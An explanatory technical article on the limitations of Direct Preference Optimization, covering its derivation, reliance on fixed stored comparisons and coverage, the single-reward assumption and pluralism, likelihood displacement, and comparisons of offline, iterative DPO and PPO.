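# Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization: Learning from a Fixed Dataset and Favouring Majority Preferences

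## What is DPO, and what does it assume about the people it learns from?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of answers. Each comparison contains a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer an annotator preferred. DPO makes the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model on its own answers, using the reward model to score them. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor newly generated answers.

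Developers use DPO to train a model on preferences after pretraining it on a large body of text and fine-tuning it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). In the 2023 experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO generally matched or outperformed RLHF. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF at its best setting. Those models are small by today's standards, but developers still use DPO. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, lists it with SFT and reinforcement learning as a typical part of training after pretraining.

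### From a comparison to a reward

Suppose an annotator reads a Reddit post and two summaries of it, and picks one. The pick alone says nothing about how much better that summary is. To get from picks to amounts, RLHF and DPO both use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

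$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a lead of 2 and 98% for a lead of 4. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on that.

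RLHF fits a reward model by looking for the rewards under which the recorded labels are most probable. It then looks for the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi$ over answers to a prompt, that does best on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

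The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The right-hand term penalises the policy for drifting from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model after SFT. Drift is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the reference gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is $0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.2\ln 0.4 \approx 0.19$.

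Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from them may receive meaningless rewards. The penalty should also keep the answers varied and stop the policy from settling on a single high-scoring one.

### How the loss follows

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

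The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ is the sum of those products over every possible answer to the prompt.

The proof starts by dividing the objective by $-\beta$, which turns the problem into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives $\log\big(\pi/(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta})\big)$, whose denominator equals $Z(x)\,\pi^*$. The quantity to minimise is therefore $\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*] - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

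The parameter $\beta$ controls how far a given reward moves the policy from the reference. If the reference policy gives equal probability to two answers with rewards 1 and 0, the optimal policy gives them 73% and 27% at $\beta = 1$, and 88% and 12% at $\beta = 0.5$.

Nobody can use the formula directly, because $Z(x)$ runs over every text the model could write. RLHF avoids the sum by reinforcement learning. DPO avoids it by algebra. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

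$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, once for each answer. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\!\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\Big)$$

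The reward has disappeared from the right-hand side, and so has the sum. It remains to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and to look for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, that is the DPO loss, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

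The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward of an answer. It is positive when training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference, and negative when less likely. Writing rewards this way does not limit which preferences or optimal policies they can represent. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of such functions contains exactly one implicit reward, as long as the reference gives every answer some probability.

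### One comparison in numbers

Whole answers have tiny probabilities, so their natural logarithms are easier to work with. The figures below are invented, except for $\beta = 0.1$, which is the default in the 2023 paper.

| Answer | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −42 | −37 | +5 | +0.5 |
| Rejected | −40 | −45 | −5 | −0.5 |

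Before training, the policy and the reference are the same model, so both implicit rewards are zero. The predicted chance of the recorded label is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. After the changes in the table, the implicit rewards differ by 1.0, the predicted chance rises to $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss falls to about 0.31. Each comparison's weight in the gradient is the probability of the wrong order under the implicit rewards, so this comparison's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27.

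To express a 73% preference at $\beta = 0.1$, the policy had to multiply the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. At $\beta = 0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, it would have had to multiply them by only $e^2$, or about 7.

### Where the answers come from

The calculation used four log-probabilities, all for the two stored answers. The loss does not include the probability of any other answer, although the policy has to spread its probability over all possible answers. In RLHF, by contrast, the KL penalty is an average over the policy's own answers, so evaluating it requires samples from the policy, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data*. DPO does not sample from the policy, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes its KL constraint as only implicit,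 through the presence of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the loss.

DPO therefore assumes that the stored comparisons contain enough information about all answers. The derivation guarantees the same optimum as RLHF only if they do. This depends on coverage, which is how well the stored answers include those that the trained policy may produce. The original recipe helps by sampling both answers from the reference policy, but in practice people reuse public datasets written by other models. Rafailov and colleagues faced this problem with Anthropic's set of 170,000 dialogues, whose answers came from a model they could not identify. They first fine-tuned a small open model, Pythia-2.8B, on the preferred answers alone, so that the reference policy would at least resemble the data.

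Offline training uses only answers stored beforehand, while online training also uses answers sampled from the model during training. Training is on-policy when the answers behind an update come from the current version of the policy. Online training can be off-policy, for example when an earlier version of the model or a different model wrote the new batch, so *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides online methods into on-policy and off-policy ones. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates whether the dataset is fixed from whose answers it holds. Standard DPO is offline, and that paper classifies it as off-policy. Even if the reference policy wrote every stored answer, the data match the policy only until the first update changes it.

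The DPO loss works with either stored pairs or answers generated during training, and developers use both. Mistral's report *Ministral 3* (2026) describes online DPO. The current policy writes two answers to each prompt, a reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one, and the DPO loss weights both answers by those probabilities instead of treating one as the winner. Mistral ran this stage after SFT for its instruction-following models, and as the last step, after reinforcement learning, for its reasoning models. The Allen Institute for AI used stored pairs for *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which went through two rounds of SFT and then DPO on the same preference data as the earlier Olmo 3 Instruct models.

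Most of the "annotators" in these pipelines need not be people. An outside analysis of Olmo 3, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), reports that in 125,000 of the pairs in its DPO data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a far smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. With data like these, DPO fits the judge's preferences, or the rule that the larger model's answer is better. The data don't reflect human disagreement unless the judge reproduces it.

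### One reward function for everyone

The reward $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on who is judging. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) notes that RLHF and DPO both use a single reward function to represent the interests of the whole population, and calls this the "preference homogeneity assumption".

If 70 of 100 annotators prefer answer A and 30 prefer B, Bradley-Terry accounts for the split with a reward gap of $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$. It assumes that everyone likes A slightly better and that the 30 votes for B are random errors, which are expected when two answers are close. But the split could also mean that 70 people strongly prefer A and 30 just as strongly prefer B. The labels don't record who gave them, so both situations produce the same dataset and the same loss. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues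 (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that preference methods of this kind treat human variation "as noise instead of signal".

Some of the disagreement is surely noise. In Rafailov and colleagues' human evaluation, people agreed with one another on 87% of judgements when one system was plainly worse, but on only 65% when the two were close. This pattern could arise if people shared the same reward and made random errors, or if they all disliked bad summaries but had different tastes in good ones. We can't tell which from agreement rates alone.

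With three or more answers, the assumption can visibly fail. Suppose half the annotators give answers A, B and C rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent among them. Overall, A beats B and B beats C 69% of the time each. A single Bradley-Terry reward that fits those two figures predicts that A beats C 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley-Terry populations need not be a Bradley-Terry population. When it isn't, no single reward function reproduces its choices, however much data one collects. DPO still returns a policy, and its implicit rewards rank answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of being preferred to an alternative drawn from the dataset.

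In their formal model, Shirali and colleagues replace the single reward function with one for each user type, a group of people assumed to share a reward function. Each type follows its own Bradley-Terry model, and the population's preference probability is the average of the types' probabilities. This is also a simplification, since members of a type still agree completely, but it allows the model to represent disagreement between types.

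### Three meanings of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model could serve everyone if one reward cannot describe them all. For example, a city might be deciding whether to close its centre to cars, when 60% of the population say yes, 30% say no and 10% would close it only at weekends.

Under *Overton pluralism*, a model gives all the reasonable answers, which here means all three positions, typically in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a poor decision produces false balance.

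A model with *steerable pluralism* faithfully takes up a given perspective on request. If told to answer as a shopkeeper who opposes the closure, it argues against the closure and doesn't return to its usual view. The designers must choose which perspectives to allow, and broad labels such as a nationality can lead to stereotypes.

Under *distributional pluralism*, the model's answers vary in the same proportions as the population's views. Over many samples, about 60% of its answers would be yes, 30% no and 10% weekends only. This works well for a model that stands in for survey respondents but badly for a customer-service system, and someone must decide which population counts. Rafailov and colleagues had already given a reason not to want it everywhere: if half of all people believe a misconception, a model should learn that they do, but it should not assert the misconception in half its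 answers.

These categories are still in use. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) sorts current methods by them, placing personalised reward models under steerable pluralism and describing opinion surveys as the usual test of distributional pluralism. It also reports an argument that ordinary preference training is compatible with Overton pluralism, because long conversational replies tend to include several views anyway.

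DPO's single reward function makes some of the three kinds of pluralism harder to achieve than others. It can give its highest score to a reply that lays out every position, and it can score answers differently when the prompt names a perspective, provided the dataset contains such prompts. A model that gives the same balanced reply every time passes the Overton test but fails the distributional one, which requires matching the population's proportions. This is harder to achieve because the optimal policy's shares depend on the reference policy, the fitted rewards and $\beta$, and nothing in the objective sets them equal to the population's 60, 30 and 10.

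## Why does DPO learn only from stored comparisons, and what can go wrong outside them?

Each training step moves the policy in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the gradient gives that direction. For a single comparison, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

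where $m$ is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. A step against this gradient pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, with a force that fades as $m$ grows. No other answer appears in the formula.

The loss therefore depends on the margin between the two answers, but not on their absolute probabilities or on where the remaining probability goes, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out. In the earlier numerical example, training took the two log-probabilities from −42 and −40 to −37 and −45, with a loss of 0.31. If it had taken them to −47 and −55 instead, the implicit rewards would be −0.5 and −1.5, so the gap would still be 1.0 and the loss 0.31. Both answers would have lost probability to other texts, and the loss would be the same whether those texts were good or bad.

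Suppose a summary invents a detail and does not appear in the stored comparisons. In RLHF, the policy would eventually generate that summary during training, and a low score would make it less likely. DPO trains only on the stored comparisons, so it gets no signal to correct the error.

The summary's probability can still change, because all answers share the model's parameters. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured this effect by taking one training step on one pair of answers. The preferred answer and others similar in meaning became more likely, the rejected answer became less likely, and the probabilities of unrelated answers barely changed. DPO therefore affects answers outside the dataset only by generalising from the stored ones.

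The loss also moves the policy on prompts where the reference needs no improvement. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove, under mild assumptions, that if DPO improves the policy on prompts where the reference is poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference was already optimal. Their result allows any definition of an optimal policy, provided that the policy never gives an answer a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Suppose, for example, that the optimal policy gives each of two answers as often as annotators prefer it. If annotators split 60 to 40 and the reference does the same, the DPO loss at $\beta = 1$ is lowest when the policy splits 69 to 31. The RLHF objective has the same optimum, so this fault does not come from the fixed dataset.

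### Global and local coverage

How much harm the missing signal can do depends on coverage. Song and colleagues analyse the case in which the reference policy wrote the stored answers. If the trained policy gives an answer 50 times the probability that the reference gave it, an error in that answer's reward counts 50 times as much as it did in the data. Global coverage puts a ceiling $C$ on this ratio for every possible policy:

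$$\max_{x,\,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\; C \qquad\text{for all }\pi$$

Local coverage requires a ceiling only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most some number $\varepsilon$.

Global coverage is a very strong condition. For any text, some possible policy puts all its probability on that text, so the reference must give every text a probability of at least $1/C$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model builds its answers from), there are about $10^{235}$ texts of 50 tokens, so $C$ must be at least that large.

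Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is enough to bound how far the DPO policy falls short of the optimum on the RLHF objective. The shortfall is at most proportional to $C$ times the square root of the average squared error in the policy's implicit rewards. They first show that the shortfall is no larger than the average reward error on answers written by the optimal policy and the trained one. Training controls the error only on answers from the reference, so they use the coverage ratio to bound the error on the other two policies' answers.

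RLHF has a bound of the same form, with the smaller local ceiling in place of $C$. It needs only local coverage because its policy can't move arbitrarily far from the reference if the reward model's outputs stay between $-R'$ and $R'$. The policy can then gain at most $2R'$ in average reward over the reference. The KL penalty can't exceed that gain, or the reference would do better on the objective, so the KL divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$.

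It is reasonable to assume that a reward model's scores are bounded, since developers routinely clip or normalise them. However, unanimous labels can increase DPO's implicit reward without limit.

RLHF's advantage is less secure than the theorem may suggest. With rewards capped at 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the bound on the divergence is 20. A policy within that bound could still raise an answer's probability by a factor of $10^{17}$, so the local ceiling can also be very large. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded divergence still allows errors to grow exponentially, and they assume that the local ceiling is reasonably small.

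### A counterexample with three answers

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage by constructing a case with three possible answers, one of which the reference model never generates. The numbers below are invented, with $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%, and 60% of annotators prefer A to B.

| Answer | Reference | Optimum | Implicit reward at the optimum | Implicit reward lowered by 0.1 | Resulting probability |
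|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.182 | +0.082 | 0.543 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.223 | −0.323 | 0.362 |
| C | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0.095 |

Lowering both implicit rewards by 0.1 multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$. The gap between the rewards stays at 0.405, so the predicted preference for A stays at 60% and the DPO loss does not change. But the probabilities of A and B now add up to only 0.905, and the remaining 0.095 must go to C. The KL divergence then contains the term $0.095\ln(0.095/0)$, which is infinite. This policy has the lowest possible DPO loss, but its value on the objective from which DPO was derived is minus infinity.

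The construction does not rely on extreme preferences or badly fitted rewards. Song and colleagues assume that the true rewards are bounded, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the implicit rewards are close to the true ones on the reference policy's answers. In the example, the average squared error of the implicit rewards is only 0.01. The theorem shows that such a policy exists and fits the data, but not that training will find it.

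The zero in the reference column is a simplification, since language models give every text some probability. If the reference model gave C a probability of one in a million, the same shift would raise the divergence from 0.02 to about 1.02 without changing the loss. The divergence would be finite, but about 50 times larger than before the shift.

Another example from the same paper uses a reference model that gives every answer some probability. Suppose the reference model writes one answer once in 10,000 times, and DPO overestimates that answer's reward by 10 while getting every other reward right. The squared error, averaged over the reference model's answers, is again only 0.01. If all the true rewards are equal and $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives this answer a probability of 69%. With a reward model whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, its probability could not exceed 0.08%. A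 dataset of 10,000 sampled answers would contain this answer about once, which is very little evidence for correcting its reward.

The DPO loss can be derived without a penalty on unseen answers. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) replace the KL penalty over all answers with one that sums only the terms for answers in the dataset, and prove that the same algebra leads to exactly the same loss. Minimising the loss is therefore as consistent with an objective that leaves unseen answers unpenalised as with the intended one.

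The two objectives can have very different optimal policies. Suppose some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as every stored answer to the same prompt. Pipano and colleagues prove that the optimal policy under the restricted penalty then reduces the probability of each stored answer, including the preferred one, to at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability. They consider the condition mild because a prompt typically has only two stored answers and almost every possible text lies outside the dataset.

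### Adding a penalty on sampled answers

Song and colleagues' method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), fixes the penalty by computing it on answers that the policy generates. At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored comparisons and samples answers from the current policy, two per prompt in their experiments, to estimate the KL divergence from the reference. The update lowers both the DPO loss and the estimated divergence, with a separate coefficient $\lambda$ weighting the divergence.

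Nobody labels or scores the sampled answers, so HyPO needs no reward model, and its penalty depends only on how much more likely an answer has become than it was under the reference model. The penalty therefore discourages unusual good answers as much as unusual bad ones.

HyPO was tested in 2024 on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the figures are averages over three runs.

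| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

For the larger model, the difference of six percentage points is well above the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.4 points for DPO and 1.9 for HyPO). The drop in divergence supports the theory, since the additional penalty should have been unnecessary if DPO's built-in one worked as intended. However, both methods used $\beta = 0.05$. A larger $\beta$ might also have kept DPO closer to the reference, and we cannot tell from the table how much of HyPO's advantage would then remain.

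On general chat, DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. The cause of this difference is less clear, because HyPO also penalized long answers. HyPO's sampling also made chat training slower, at 18 hours per epoch compared with 3 for DPO.

HyPO's summaries still had a lower win rate than those of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that coverage may not explain all of RLHF's advantage, and that a separate reward model may generalise better to new answers.

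### When both answers lose probability

In the counterexample, the preferred answer lost probability along with the rejected one. The same thing happens in real training, as several groups, including Pal and colleagues, reported in 2024. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement, where the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls even as the loss decreases.

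Razin and colleagues reproduced this displacement with a single prompt, which asked the model to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and much of it went to "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as a lower-case "yes" gained instead. They call displacement catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse answers, as in the OLMo case, and benign if it goes to answers that are just as good.

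These results are surprising because, if every answer had its own parameter, a small step on one comparison would always make the preferred answer more likely. A language model instead represents each token by a vector, called its unembedding, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. A DPO step moves the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Other tokens become more or less likely depending on how well their vectors align with that difference.

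A simplified case with invented numbers shows how "Yes" can gain probability. Each word's vector is reduced to a single number that measures how affirmative the word is, with +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Preferring "No" to "Never" gives a difference of $-1-(-2) = +1$, which points towards affirmation. If the model starts with 10% on "Yes", 85% on "No" and 5% on "Never", a step of size 1 in this direction changes these to 46%, 53% and 1%. The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 17 to 46, as the loss requires, but both words have lost probability to "Yes".

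For longer answers, the model's hidden states matter as well. These are the vectors that it computes as it reads the prompt and the answer so far. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states over the preferred answer and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one. From their analysis, Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

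A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly, and it predicts more displacement. To test this prediction, they ranked the comparisons in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, by score, took 512 comparisons at each of five points in the ranking, and trained on each subset separately. Training on higher-scoring subsets always lowered the preferred answers' probability more, while training on the lowest-scoring subsets raised it. Pal and colleagues had attributed displacement to pairs that differ by only a few edits, but ranking the same data by edit distance did not predict it.

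Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, use the derivatives of the loss to explain displacement. The derivative with respect to the rejected answer's probability is larger than the one for the preferred answer by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_\theta(y_l)$. If the preferred answer has probability 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.01, it is 40 times larger. They conclude that DPO increasingly suppresses the rejected answer and loses its ability to raise the preferred one. Since the two answers share many tokens, the preferred answer's probability then tends to fall too.

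This imbalance arises partly because the derivatives are taken with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the two derivatives are equal and opposite, and the appendix to *3D-Properties* finds token-level gradients of similar size for both answers. The explanation therefore depends largely on the tokens the two answers share, which makes it close to the explanation based on similarity.

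Yan and colleagues also trained a tiny network with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in a comparison. The preferred answers first gained probability and later lost it, while the two unseen answers gained probability. Training repeated the same few comparisons for up to 2,000 epochs, whereas DPO training usually lasts about one, so the experiment exaggerates the effect.

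In a language model, the lost probability need not spread evenly. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect" that Ren and Sutherland found, in which lowering the probability of rejected answers concentrates probability on the token that is already most likely at each position. The cause is the softmax function, which turns the model's scores for tokens into probabilities. Lowering one token's log-probability by gradient descent raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training lowers the last one. After one step of size 1 on the scores, the probabilities are about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The two middle tokens have become less likely, although no annotator rejected them.

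### Where displacement does harm

Displacement is dangerous when most alternatives to the preferred answer are bad, as in mathematics, where few answers to a problem are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning, and names displacement as a possible reason.

Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to each request, and a judge model marked which were refusals. The researchers preferred refusals to other answers and used a reward model to choose between two answers of the same kind. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates on test prompts fell similarly.

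For more than 70% of the prompts, both stored answers were refusals. Training on these pairs taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, but it also made both refusals less likely and answers that complied more likely. The models had written the stored answers themselves, so the failure did not come from using another model's data. Comparisons between a refusal and a harmful answer would have shown that refusing was preferred, but the dataset had too few of them.

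Keeping only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rates. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer, also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, preferred answers also largely kept their probability under a loss with an SFT term, but the paper did not test the same loss without one.

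Pipano and colleagues changed the penalty instead. Their SquaredPO loss divides $\beta$ by the ratio of an answer's current probability to its reference probability, so the effective $\beta$ rises as a preferred answer becomes less likely. They report less displacement than with DPO and competitive performance in tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The change makes the stored answers less likely to lose probability, but no new answers are judged during training.

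### Where generalisation makes it useful

A fall in the preferred answers' probability does not by itself mean that training has failed. Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2-33B on mathematics problems with four combinations of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the average log-probability per token before and after DPO.

| Source of preferred answers | Source of rejected answers | Preferred | Rejected |
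|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | The model itself | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 |
| Dataset solutions | The model itself | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 |
| The model itself | A Qwen model | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 |
| Dataset solutions | A Qwen model | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 |

Preferred answers became less likely only in the first row, the combination with the best test scores. Over a 300-token answer, the small change per token more than halves the answer's probability. The model presumably moved towards other correct solutions, which would make this displacement harmless, but log-probabilities alone can't confirm that.

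Song and colleagues argue that displacement can be desirable, because the best answer is often missing from the dataset. Suppose three answers to a customer's complaint are curt, polite and very polite, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the dataset compares only the first two. If the model represents politeness as a single feature, it can learn from those comparisons that each degree of politeness adds 1 to the reward. Starting from equal probabilities with $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy then gives the three answers 9%, 24% and 67%. The polite answer falls from 33% to 24%, although annotators preferred it, because probability moves to the very polite answer, which they never saw.

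If customers found the very polite answer insincere and its true reward were −2, the policy would still give it a probability of 67% and fit the stored comparisons just as well. A reward model trained on the same comparisons could make the same mistake, so RLHF would need new judgements of very polite answers to correct it.

Song and colleagues tested both possibilities on synthetic data. In one experiment, 100 answers shared 16 features, and the comparisons covered only 50 of them. The best answer was not among those 50, but DPO and an online reinforcement learning method both made it more likely, while the preferred answers became less likely. In the other experiment, 500 answers had no features in common, so comparisons among half of them gave no information about the rest, whose rewards were random. DPO still raised the average probability of the answers it had no data on.

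## Does training on fresh answers work better, and why?

If DPO goes wrong on answers that nobody has compared, an obvious remedy is to compare some of them. Iterative DPO does this in rounds. It starts by fitting a reward model to the stored comparisons, as RLHF does. The current policy then generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a new comparison. Ordinary DPO training on the new comparisons produces the next policy, and the cycle repeats. A person, a stronger language model or a set of software tests can replace the reward model. Online DPO usually means the same procedure with shorter rounds, sometimes with new answers generated at every training step.

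Some versions keep the original reference policy throughout, while others replace it with the latest policy at the start of each round. Replacing it lets changes accumulate. If an answer becomes twice as likely as under the current reference in each of three rounds, it ends up eight times as likely as under the original model.

Online and offline training use the same loss and differ only in how the data arrive. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by saving every comparison from an online run in its original order and then running the offline algorithm on the saved file. Starting from the same model, the offline run made the same updates and reached the same result, apart from small numerical differences due to hardware.

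Shuffling the saved comparisons slightly did not affect performance, but heavier shuffling made it worse. The answers apparently need to come from a recent version of the policy, but not necessarily the latest. This suggests that semi-online training could work, which updates the copy of the model that writes the answers periodically rather than at every step. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) studies this approach using the standard DPO loss, with the starting model as the default reference.

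### Early comparisons with PPO

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO on dialogue, safety and programming. It used Llama-2-7B for dialogue and safety, and CodeLlama-34B for the programming results below.

| Method | Dialogue reward | Helpfulness | Safe answers | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | −2.12 | 52.1% | 15.2% |
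| DPO | 0.611 | −2.86 | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | −2.96 | 99.9% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | +1.69 | 99.5% | 22.4% |

The dialogue reward comes from a reward model that was not used in training. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, a model released with the safety dataset. The last column gives the share of problems from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks, that a model solved by writing 1,000 programs and submitting ten.

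On dialogue, iterative DPO closed a little over 60% of the reward gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to DPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO's lead was smaller against iterative DPO, at 36% to 28%.

Offline DPO's safety depended on careful data preparation. With a starting model that had never seen answers like those in the comparisons, DPO gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning that model on the dataset's safe answers first raised the rate to 71.8%. Removing comparisons between two unsafe answers raised it further to 80.8%. Also removing comparisons between two safe answers raised it to 95.8%, but the helpfulness score fell from +2.46 to −2.86, presumably because those pairs had taught the model which safe answers were useful. Iterative DPO reached 99.9% without such filtering, though it was much less helpful than PPO.

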